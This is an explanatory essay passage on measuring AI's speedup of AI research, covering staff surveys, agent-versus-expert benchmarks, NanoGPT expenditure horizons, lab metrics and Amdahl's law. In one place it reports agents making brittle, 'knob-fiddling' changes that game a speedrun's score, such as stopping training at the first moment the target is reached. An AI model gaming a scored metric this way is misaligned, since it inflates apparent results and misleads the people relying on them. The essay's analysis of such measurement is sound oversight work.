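The gap also comes from different people using different tools. The developers in METR's trial used AI from early 2025, while Anthropic's staff rated much stronger models. Anthropic argues that its staff choose not to give Claude the kinds of tasks where AI was unhelpful in METR's trial, such as those involving large codebases or unwritten knowledge. Its staff may therefore be better at deciding when to use AI. However, METR's developers could also choose not to use AI, and they still misjudged its effect.

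The error could instead be larger at Anthropic. METR's developers did about half of their tasks without AI during the trial, so they had recent unassisted work to compare against. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who hadn't personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to rely on months-old memories of coding without AI.

Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments, but better tools could explain part of the difference, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both survey and experimental evidence from the same people on the same measure.

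The 2025 gap is therefore a good reason to expect self-reports to be too high, but it isn't a reliable way to correct them. An analyst who has only a survey should give a range of corrected figures. For Mythos Preview, the three corrections give figures from 1.6x to 3.6x, so they fall on both sides of a 2x threshold.

### What surveys are good for

Surveys can cover cases that trials can't. An AI company can cheaply survey its staff about a model it hasn't released. Outsiders knew about the reported gains from Anthropic's best internal model in October 2026 only because METR had access to the company's polls and staff. Greenblatt thinks careful surveys of employees, managers and leadership are among the best ways to assess a company's speedup, especially from models that the public can't use.

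Survey respondents can also explain why AI helps or where it fails. In Anthropic's August survey, some people said they spent more time on Claude-assisted tasks because they had to clean up Claude's code, while others said Claude helped them persist with work they would once have abandoned. An average time saving would combine these effects into one number.

A series of surveys may be most useful for showing the direction of change. If people always overestimate by the same factor, the factor cancels when one report is divided by another. Staff who reported 6x for Mythos 5 and 12x for its successor would then have doubled their speedup, whatever the true values were. But the factor may grow as AI gets better, since people take on more work that is quick with AI and not very valuable. A later poll may also attract more enthusiasts. Anthropic's series changed its sample and its method, so it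 is fair evidence that the speedup rose but poor evidence of how fast it rose.

Surveys are also useful alongside other evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR describing Anthropic's interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of capabilities progress, but "challenging to interpret". Many other multipliers would also be consistent with these results. METR's wider findings at Anthropic rely more on measured progress.

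### Writing a better survey

METR mainly advises AI companies to define the question carefully and to ask about value. Its own question about months of work is a good model because it specifies the baseline (no AI, rather than last year's models), the period and the quantity. A company that also wants to know how much time its staff save should ask about that separately and report the two results together. METR also found that a long questionnaire tired respondents, so a few good questions are better than many.

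Employees may not be the best judges of their work's value. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, because they are closer to being experts on what AI tools are worth to a company. They could also be biased, particularly if they had argued for buying the tools, but comparing their answers with employees' own would show how much the estimate depends on who is asked.

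For a question about a threshold, METR recommends either letting people enter any percentage or including an option close to "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1%. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, reporting missing answers as missing, and describing respondents' access to the model and how long they had it. If the company wants to discuss surprising answers with respondents, METR recommends that it also discuss a random selection of the others and publish the results from before and after the conversations.

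A larger sample reduces only random error. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, which is roughly what the range for Opus 4.6 implies, 16 answers give the geometric mean to within about 28% and 130 answers to within about 9%. More answers don't reduce an error that everyone shares or the bias from hearing mostly from enthusiasts. Choosing 60 people at random from the staff list and persuading nearly all of them to reply would be better than collecting 130 volunteers on Slack.

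METR would also like to survey the same people again over time, which would let researchers compare their forecasts with what they later report. If people who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 then report 2x, they were too optimistic about how fast the tools would improve, though the 2x could also be wrong.

A company would have to measure the perception gap again to find out how large it is now. It could do so with little effort by adapting METR's pilot, which compared a new model with an older one on a fine-tuning script. Each participant could try both models on similar tasks and then estimate how much faster the new one had made them. If participants reported 3x and the timed speedup was 1.8x, they would be overestimating by a factor of about 1.7. That factor would apply only to the difference between the two models, but it would be based on the company's own staff using current tools.

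## Timing AI agents against human experts

A company can also compare an AI agent's time or score on a research task with that of human experts, instead of studying people who use AI. The experts have to work without AI only once, because their results serve as the baseline for every later model.

Many of these tests resemble RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring solutions automatically and comparing agents with experts under time limits. METR (2026) cites it in a July note on agents' costs as an example of agents beating humans on small budgets and losing to them on large ones.

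The measured speedup depends on the score at which testers compare the agent with the expert. Suppose an agent gets 60 points in an hour and then stops improving, while an expert gains 10 points an hour for as long as she works. At 60 points, the agent is six times as fast. It never reaches 70, so at that score it has no speedup. METR explains this early plateau with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then run out, so running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

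### What a 52x result means

Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3x as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52x as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

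The 52x is how much faster the finished code runs. A training run that used to take 52 minutes would now take one, whether Mythos Preview found the changes in ten minutes or ten days, so the figure doesn't directly measure the pace of research. Calculating a worker speedup would require knowing how long a person would need to reach 52x, and how long someone spent setting up and checking the model's attempt. Anthropic gives a human time only for 4x, so the result shows that Mythos Preview did more than four to eight hours' worth of skilled work on this task, but not how much more.

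Human progress on such tasks is far from proportional to time spent, so scaling up the human time to match a 52x speedup, which gives 52 to 104 hours, is unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives human equivalents for a test of speeding up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. A 4x speedup represents one hour of human effort, 200x represents eight hours and 300x represents forty. Going from one hour to eight multiplies the speedup by 50, while going from eight to forty multiplies it by only 1.5. Opus 5 reached 449x, which is above the highest human figure and so has no known equivalent in hours.

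The measured speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic has since added a harder version of the training task, which starts from code that is already optimised. Opus 5 averaged a 69x speedup on the original and 14x on the harder version, while Mythos 5 scored 70x and 8x. On the harder version, Opus 5's code ran 1.7 times as fast as Mythos 5's, though the two were nearly equal on the original. Anthropic warns against reading the multiples as real-world training speedups, and says that comparisons between models, or with a human on the same task, are more informative.

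Anthropic originally used these tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up AI research much. It never intended a pass as evidence that a model could. Opus 5 beat the human thresholds on all but two tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on the suite to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold for AI research. In the same system card, Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of AI progress, and said the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

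### Converting a test result into a speedup

Converting an agent's result into a speedup requires counting its failures and the researcher's time. Suppose a task takes a researcher 8 hours by hand. If she gives it to an agent, she spends 1.5 hours prompting and running the agent and checking the result. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and she redoes the failures by hand.

expected time = time spent on the agent + chance of failure × time by hand

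= 1.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.7 hours

The speedup is 8 ÷ 4.7, or 1.7x.

Failures account for 3.2 of the 4.7 hours. Even if she spent no time on the agent, the speedup would be only 8 ÷ 3.2, or 2.5x. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 1.7x |
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 2.3 | 3.5x |
| Prompting and checking take half an hour | 3.7 | 2.2x |
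| She waits three more hours while the agent runs | 7.7 | 1.04x |
| Agent succeeds 15% of the time | 8.3 | 0.96x |
| She lets the agent try again before doing it by hand | 3.4 | 2.4x |

The last row assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is probably optimistic, because an agent that fails for lack of an idea is likely to lack it on the second attempt too. Using the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds in more than about 19% (1.5 ÷ 8) of attempts.

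The formula also assumes that she notices every failure. If she misses a quarter of them, her expected time falls to 3.9 hours and her speedup appears to rise to 2.1x, but one task in ten is wrong. But a failed attempt may leave her with usable code, so that redoing the task takes less than 8 hours and the true speedup is higher than 1.7x.

### Why a time horizon is not a speedup

METR's time horizon supplies two of the numbers in this formula, how long a task takes by hand and the chance of success, but not the time a person spends on the agent. METR (2026) updated its estimates in January with more tasks. According to figures Anthropic cites, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could only establish that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

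The horizon rose 180-fold between Opus 3 and Opus 4.6, but nobody's work sped up nearly that much. By definition, an agent fails half of the tasks at its horizon. If a person redoes the failed ones by hand, the speedup on tasks of that length can't exceed 2x, even if the agent is free and instant. With 1.5 hours of prompting and checking, a 12-hour task would take 7.5 hours on average, a speedup of 1.6x. A longer horizon helps mainly because the agent succeeds more often on shorter tasks and people can hand over larger pieces of work at once.

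METR notes two further limits of the metric. It scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, which loses information when a task has a range of possible scores. It also doesn't fully specify how much money or computing power the agent may use, which matters once running an agent costs about as much as paying a person.

### Comparing agents and humans by cost

METR's July note proposes an "expenditure horizon" to deal with both limits. This is the budget at which an agent and a human would improve a result by the same amount. Below that budget the agent would improve it more, and above it the human would.

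METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR (2026) had earlier noted that, as of April, contributors had credited four recent records to AI agents.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together improved the time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, the two methods suggested about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The estimate leaves out some of the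 thinking behind the records. One contributor had spent roughly 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and he didn't attribute that time to any particular record.

METR then ran six models as agents for up to five days each, at up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 improved the time the most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. METR equates gains of this size to one or two human contributions.

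The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An expenditure horizon doesn't translate directly into a speedup either. At the horizon, the agent saves nothing, since a human would have made the same progress for the same money. The saving comes from using the agent for the cheap improvements and then switching to people. Suppose an agent gets a 1% improvement for $500 and can't improve on that with more money. A human would have needed $2,500 for the same improvement, so the horizon is $2,500 and the saving is $2,000. If the project needs ten such improvements and people make the other nine, it costs $23,000 instead of $25,000, a gain of only 1.09x. This assumes, as METR does, that the agent's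 work doesn't make the remaining improvements harder for people to find.

METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on NanoGPT progress. It didn't measure people working with agents, who might do much better than either alone. It also expects the measure to stop working eventually. If agents became cheaper than humans at every budget, the human and agent curves would never cross, so there would be no horizon to report. By many definitions, AI research would then be automated.

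### The tasks are easy to score

Kirgis and colleagues note that most tests of AI research have an agent improve a fixed metric that a program can check. Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, but it excludes much of what researchers do, such as choosing a hypothesis or deciding that an approach has failed.

Agents can do very well on long tasks that have a clear score. In an Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the possible gain in performance. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the researchers' roughly 80 hours of work would have cost $12,000, so the agents recovered about four times as much of the gain for perhaps 1.5 times the money. However,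 humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Even on a well-defined task, a better score may overstate the value of an agent's work. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun to review the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some as brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. He described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for improving other models. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says agents rarely perform as well in real-world scenarios as on benchmarks, so it treats benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds.

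Public tasks also leak into training data. METR found that agents started from an older NanoGPT record had already learned about later improvements. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but other agents contributed to recent records and have already made some of the improvements that agents are good at finding. The NanoGPT horizons may therefore be too short.

### The experts lack context

People hired to provide a human baseline are often new to the problem, while a company's own staff may have worked on similar code for years. One of METR's NanoGPT contributors spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. His latest took 10 minutes, though he called that unrepresentative. Using 70 hours as the human baseline would make an agent look far more useful to him than it is.

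In the worked example, suppose the researcher knows the code so well that she can do the task in 4 hours instead of 8. Her expected time with the agent is then 1.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1 hours, and the speedup falls from 1.7x to 1.3x. It would fall less if she could also check the agent's work faster than an outsider. Testers who want a figure for a particular company should therefore time people who already know its code.

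### Agents fail on open-ended work

Kirgis and colleagues also tested agents on research questions that have no automatic score. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for renting GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing for a conference. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1, a strong reject.

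The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistical problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected each of its early ideas after small experiments and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which one of the graders called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

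Under the formula, a researcher would lose time by handing a whole project to an agent with a success rate of zero on such projects. She could still save time by handing over the engineering and making the decisions herself. Her speedup would then depend on how much of the project she could split into pieces that an agent can finish and she can quickly check.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as the paper discloses. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research.

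How much these failures matter depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude is already good at this. Cunningham and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which AI improves rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, so the remaining research limits progress.

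Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is mixed. The company took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and had models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The choice of which decisions to compare can therefore make a model look better or worse than a researcher.

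### Estimates from coding-agent transcripts

Another way to compare agents with experts is to estimate how long work that people have already done with an agent would have taken without one. This avoids artificial tasks, but it relies on an estimated human baseline instead of a measured one.

METR used this method to produce its figures of 1.5x to 13x for seven of its staff. To measure time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message to the agent, counting overlapping sessions once. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand. The model gave no credit for failed work, but the time people spent on that work still counted, so the method partly accounts for failures. It misses time that people spent reading the agent's output without typing anything, or redoing its work by hand.

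METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates. The two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, and the model's were mostly higher. When METR asked several staff how much faster the agent had made them, they all gave lower figures than the transcript method did. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so this is a good reason to think the transcript figures are too high. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR thinks running several agents at once may save a lot of time, though some of the extra tasks may not be worth much.

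Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using the finished code instead of transcripts. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. For 41 core contributors, 8% of the days on which they contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. But about 75% of the days contained less than 12 hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI regards the results as only an upper bound on the time saved.

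Estimates of human time mean least for Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Dividing four years by one month gives a ratio of 48x, but Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. METR proposes testing whether time savings calculated from transcripts predict the speedup measured in a randomised trial.

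## Public tools and unreleased models

METR's trials timed people working with tools that anyone could buy. Staff at companies that train the most capable models may already have the next model, run many more agents on it and connect them to internal systems. Trials with public tools therefore probably understate their speedup, although these staff also do different work, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

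### The lead from unreleased models

In 2026, the gap between internal use and public release ranged from weeks to more than three months. Anthropic polled its staff about Mythos Preview in March and published the model's system card in April. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, the date of its launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026). By then, an outside tester quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) had been using it "for months", and OpenAI's own staff had presumably had it for at least as long. Part of that wait was due to the US government, which asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Such limits don't by themselves stop a developer's own staff from using a model, so they can lengthen the time staff have it before the public does.

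The evidence that OpenAI staff had GPT-6 Astra before its release is indirect. Willison noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents was flat at about $150 in early summer, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff gained access to Astra in late July. OpenAI had released the model by 6 September, when he was writing, so staff would have had it about six weeks before the public.

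Anthropic's lead was longer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three models, codenamed Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August–September) and Model 4 (September–October). It had released none of them when METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR also learned of a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

Leaving out unreleased models changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 estimated that the company was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

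Staff don't always have free use of the newest model. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, OpenAI cut the computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models by 59.2%, and its researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. These figures cover training experiments, but similar restrictions on using Astra as an assistant would shorten the lead.

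Even after a model is released, the public may get a version that is weaker at AI research, as happened with Fable 5. If Anthropic's staff use Fable 5 without its restrictions on frontier AI research, a public trial on AI research tasks would understate how much the model helps them.

### Computing power, tools and tasks

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 a day of inference (running a trained model) at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600 a month, about fifteen times the $856 that the average developer spent in April at the software firm that told its engineers to double their pull requests. Giving each of the 57 developers in METR's second trial $12,600 of inference a month would cost about $718,000 a month.

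Researchers at a laboratory can also run far more experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with about half used for research and development. OpenAI reports that it ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. It adds that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase.

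Agents inside a laboratory also have access to systems that outsiders can't use. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, but it chose the example, so the time saved may not be typical. OpenAI has similar anecdotes about research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions where several of its teams help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other system improvements. In METR's first trial, by contrast, AI often lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers had about their projects.

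OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, use grew in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The open-source developers in METR's trial mostly fixed bugs and added features, which falls under building. If agents help more with running and analysing experiments than with building, a trial like this understates the speedup at a laboratory. If researchers spend much of their week deciding what to do or waiting for experiments, it could overstate the speedup. Review can also limit the gain: according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the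 code.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of AI's role in their research, but none of them measures a speedup. Anthropic introduced its automation index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's figure for internal coding from its GPT-5.6 launch post.

| Company | Measure | What it counts | Reported figures |
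|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automation index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Claude's share of code | Share of code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8x the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
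| OpenAI | "Research intern" | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Goal reached by September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour | Below 1 before June 2026, 3.1 in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Internal coding | Share of research computing power that runs models for the company's own coding | 100-fold rise in the six months to July 2026 |

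The same value of the automation index can go with very different speedups. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI. If supervising Claude takes as long as doing that work by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest, the speedup is 1x. If supervision takes no time, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35x. If AI also halves the time for the other 74%, it is 1 ÷ 0.37, or 2.7x. The index can also rise sharply when Claude goes from doing most of a type of work to leading it, even if people save little extra time. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any error in their ratings carries over to the index.

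Anthropic considers the eightfold rise in its code figures almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in its August Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, but that it didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

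OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a level of ability, and Fortune (2026) points out that the company judged by its own metrics that it had reached that level. Part of its evidence comes from an AI classifier that rated whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, excluding uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Calculating a speedup would require knowing how long those interventions took and how much time researchers lost on failed attempts.

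Adding the 3.1 agent workdays to the researcher's own day would suggest a 4.1x speedup only if an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of the researcher's. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a full workday to the count even if it fails.

The 100-fold figure describes an input, and its starting point is unknown. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, but it could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research. In their model, better AI adds more to research when inference makes up a larger part of research spending, so the effect could still be small after a 100-fold rise from almost nothing. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its progress to lag behind its usage metrics.

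### Correcting an outside reading

Anyone who has only an outside trial can roughly correct for a laboratory's lead in models. Suppose the trial finds a 1.5x speedup with the best public model, while a laboratory's staff use a model four months ahead. Suppose also that the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the recent pace, and that each point makes researchers 9% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues derived that rough 9% figure from the 4x figure in Anthropic's staff survey.

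lead in points = 15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5

extra gain = 1.09^5 = 1.54

speedup inside = 1.5 × 1.54 = 2.3x

If the threshold for a pause were 2x, anyone relying on the outside trial would miss that it had been crossed. At a gain of 9% per point, a lead of less than three months is enough to raise the speedup from 1.5x to 2x. This result is sensitive to both the lead and the gain per point.

| Lead of the internal model | Speedup at 4% per point | Speedup at 9% per point |
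|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 months | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| 4 months | 1.8x | 2.3x |
| 6 months | 2.0x | 2.9x |

The 4% column is close to what the same calculation would give if the true gain in Anthropic's survey had been 2x instead of 4x. Staff probably overestimated their gain, so 9% may be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the return to each extra point has been rising, so an average over the past two years could be too low for the newest models.

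The correction also assumes that the trial's results are current. If the organisers take another four months to run and publish the trial, staff would be eight months ahead, the lead would be 10 points and the corrected speedup would be 3.6x. A laboratory that improves faster than the industry's frontier would gain more than five points in four months.

The calculation also assumes that each index point adds the same percentage, which can't hold indefinitely if AI speeds up only part of the job. The correction leaves out the laboratory's larger budget, its tools and its different tasks. A laboratory could remove one source of guesswork by publishing how many index points separate its best internal model from its best public one.

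### Measuring from inside

A lab's staff can measure its speedup directly, but the lab has a stake in the result. OpenAI reports that nearly 98% of its employees use Codex, up from roughly 40% a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* notes that the company selling the product is also measuring its success. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

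Outside evaluators need a company's permission, and the terms vary. For METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence.

METR had much deeper access for its assessment of Anthropic between August and October. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, spending on agents over time and internal analyses of the speedup, and they met often with two Anthropic specialists on the subject. Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and interviews excluded some topics.

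In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to its summary, reprinted in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

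Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold the methods, but withholding them prevents outsiders from testing how much of the acceleration came from AI. thezvi suggests that Congress ask to see the full report.

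Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Relying on donations reduces METR's financial conflict of interest, but it still needs an invitation to work inside a company.

Companies could publish some useful figures that would reveal much less than the redacted evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share, including how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ideally, they want a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises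 with extra capability. A laboratory could run one in the weeks before a release by giving the new model to randomly chosen staff first, and an outside evaluator could publish the resulting productivity multiplier without describing the model.

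## From faster workers to faster AI progress

Suppose a laboratory has run such a trial and established that its staff work 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI. It probably won't develop its next model 2.3 times as fast, because some of the development time doesn't depend on how fast people work.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster:

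speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the invented project below, AI makes coding and analysis ten times as fast.

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 6 | 0.6 |
| Analysing results | 4 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 6 | 6 |
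| Choosing what to try and discussing it | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

Suppose a project takes 20 days, half of them spent on coding and analysis. If AI makes that half ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days, a speedup of only 1.8x. Making coding and analysis a hundred times as fast would raise this to 1.98x. Even if they took no time, the other ten days would limit the speedup to 2x.

A company has the same problem because its staff depend on each other. Suppose ten people prepare training runs, ten others evaluate the results, and each person can handle one run a month. AI then makes the preparers four times as fast. The evaluators can still handle only ten runs a month, so the company completes no more than before, even though half its staff can truthfully report a 4x speedup. If six of the preparers retrain as evaluators, four people can prepare 16 runs and sixteen can evaluate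 them, a speedup of 1.6x. Amdahl's law also gives 1.6x, so it describes a company that has already reassigned its staff in this way.

Anthropic reports a backlog in code review and says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. It suggests that spotting and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

### When people change how they work

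Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes that the project stays the same. When code takes less time to write, researchers can write more of it to save time on the steps that are still slow. Suppose the researcher spends an extra day using AI to write tests and small simulations that would have taken ten days by hand. These catch mistakes before she launches the large experiments, which saves her three days of waiting. The project now takes 11 + 1 − 3 = 9 days, a speedup of 2.2x, which is more than the 2x maximum that Amdahl's law gives.

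The share of work that AI speeds up can also grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all get done, where better AI shrinks the share that only humans can do. If that share falls from half of the work to a quarter, and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the overall speedup rises from 1.8x to 3.1x. A calculation based on this year's share would underestimate next year's speedup.

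### When experiments wait for computing power

The law can also be too optimistic. The table assumes that the researcher still waits six days for her experiments, but if all her colleagues work faster too, they will submit more experiments to the same chips. If those chips were already fully used, the company can't run more experiments of the same size. Its researchers then gain only by choosing better experiments or making them smaller.

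Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Running AI agents also requires chips, which may leave fewer for experiments.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says limited computing power is one reason faster staff don't speed up progress by the same amount, since researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. A shortage of chips would matter less if researchers could make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, used earlier to compare two kinds of work, also measures how readily researchers' labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and faster staff can keep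 increasing research output on the same chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

The table shows how much research output would rise in a standard economic model if staff became faster and computing power stayed the same. The model weights the two inputs equally.

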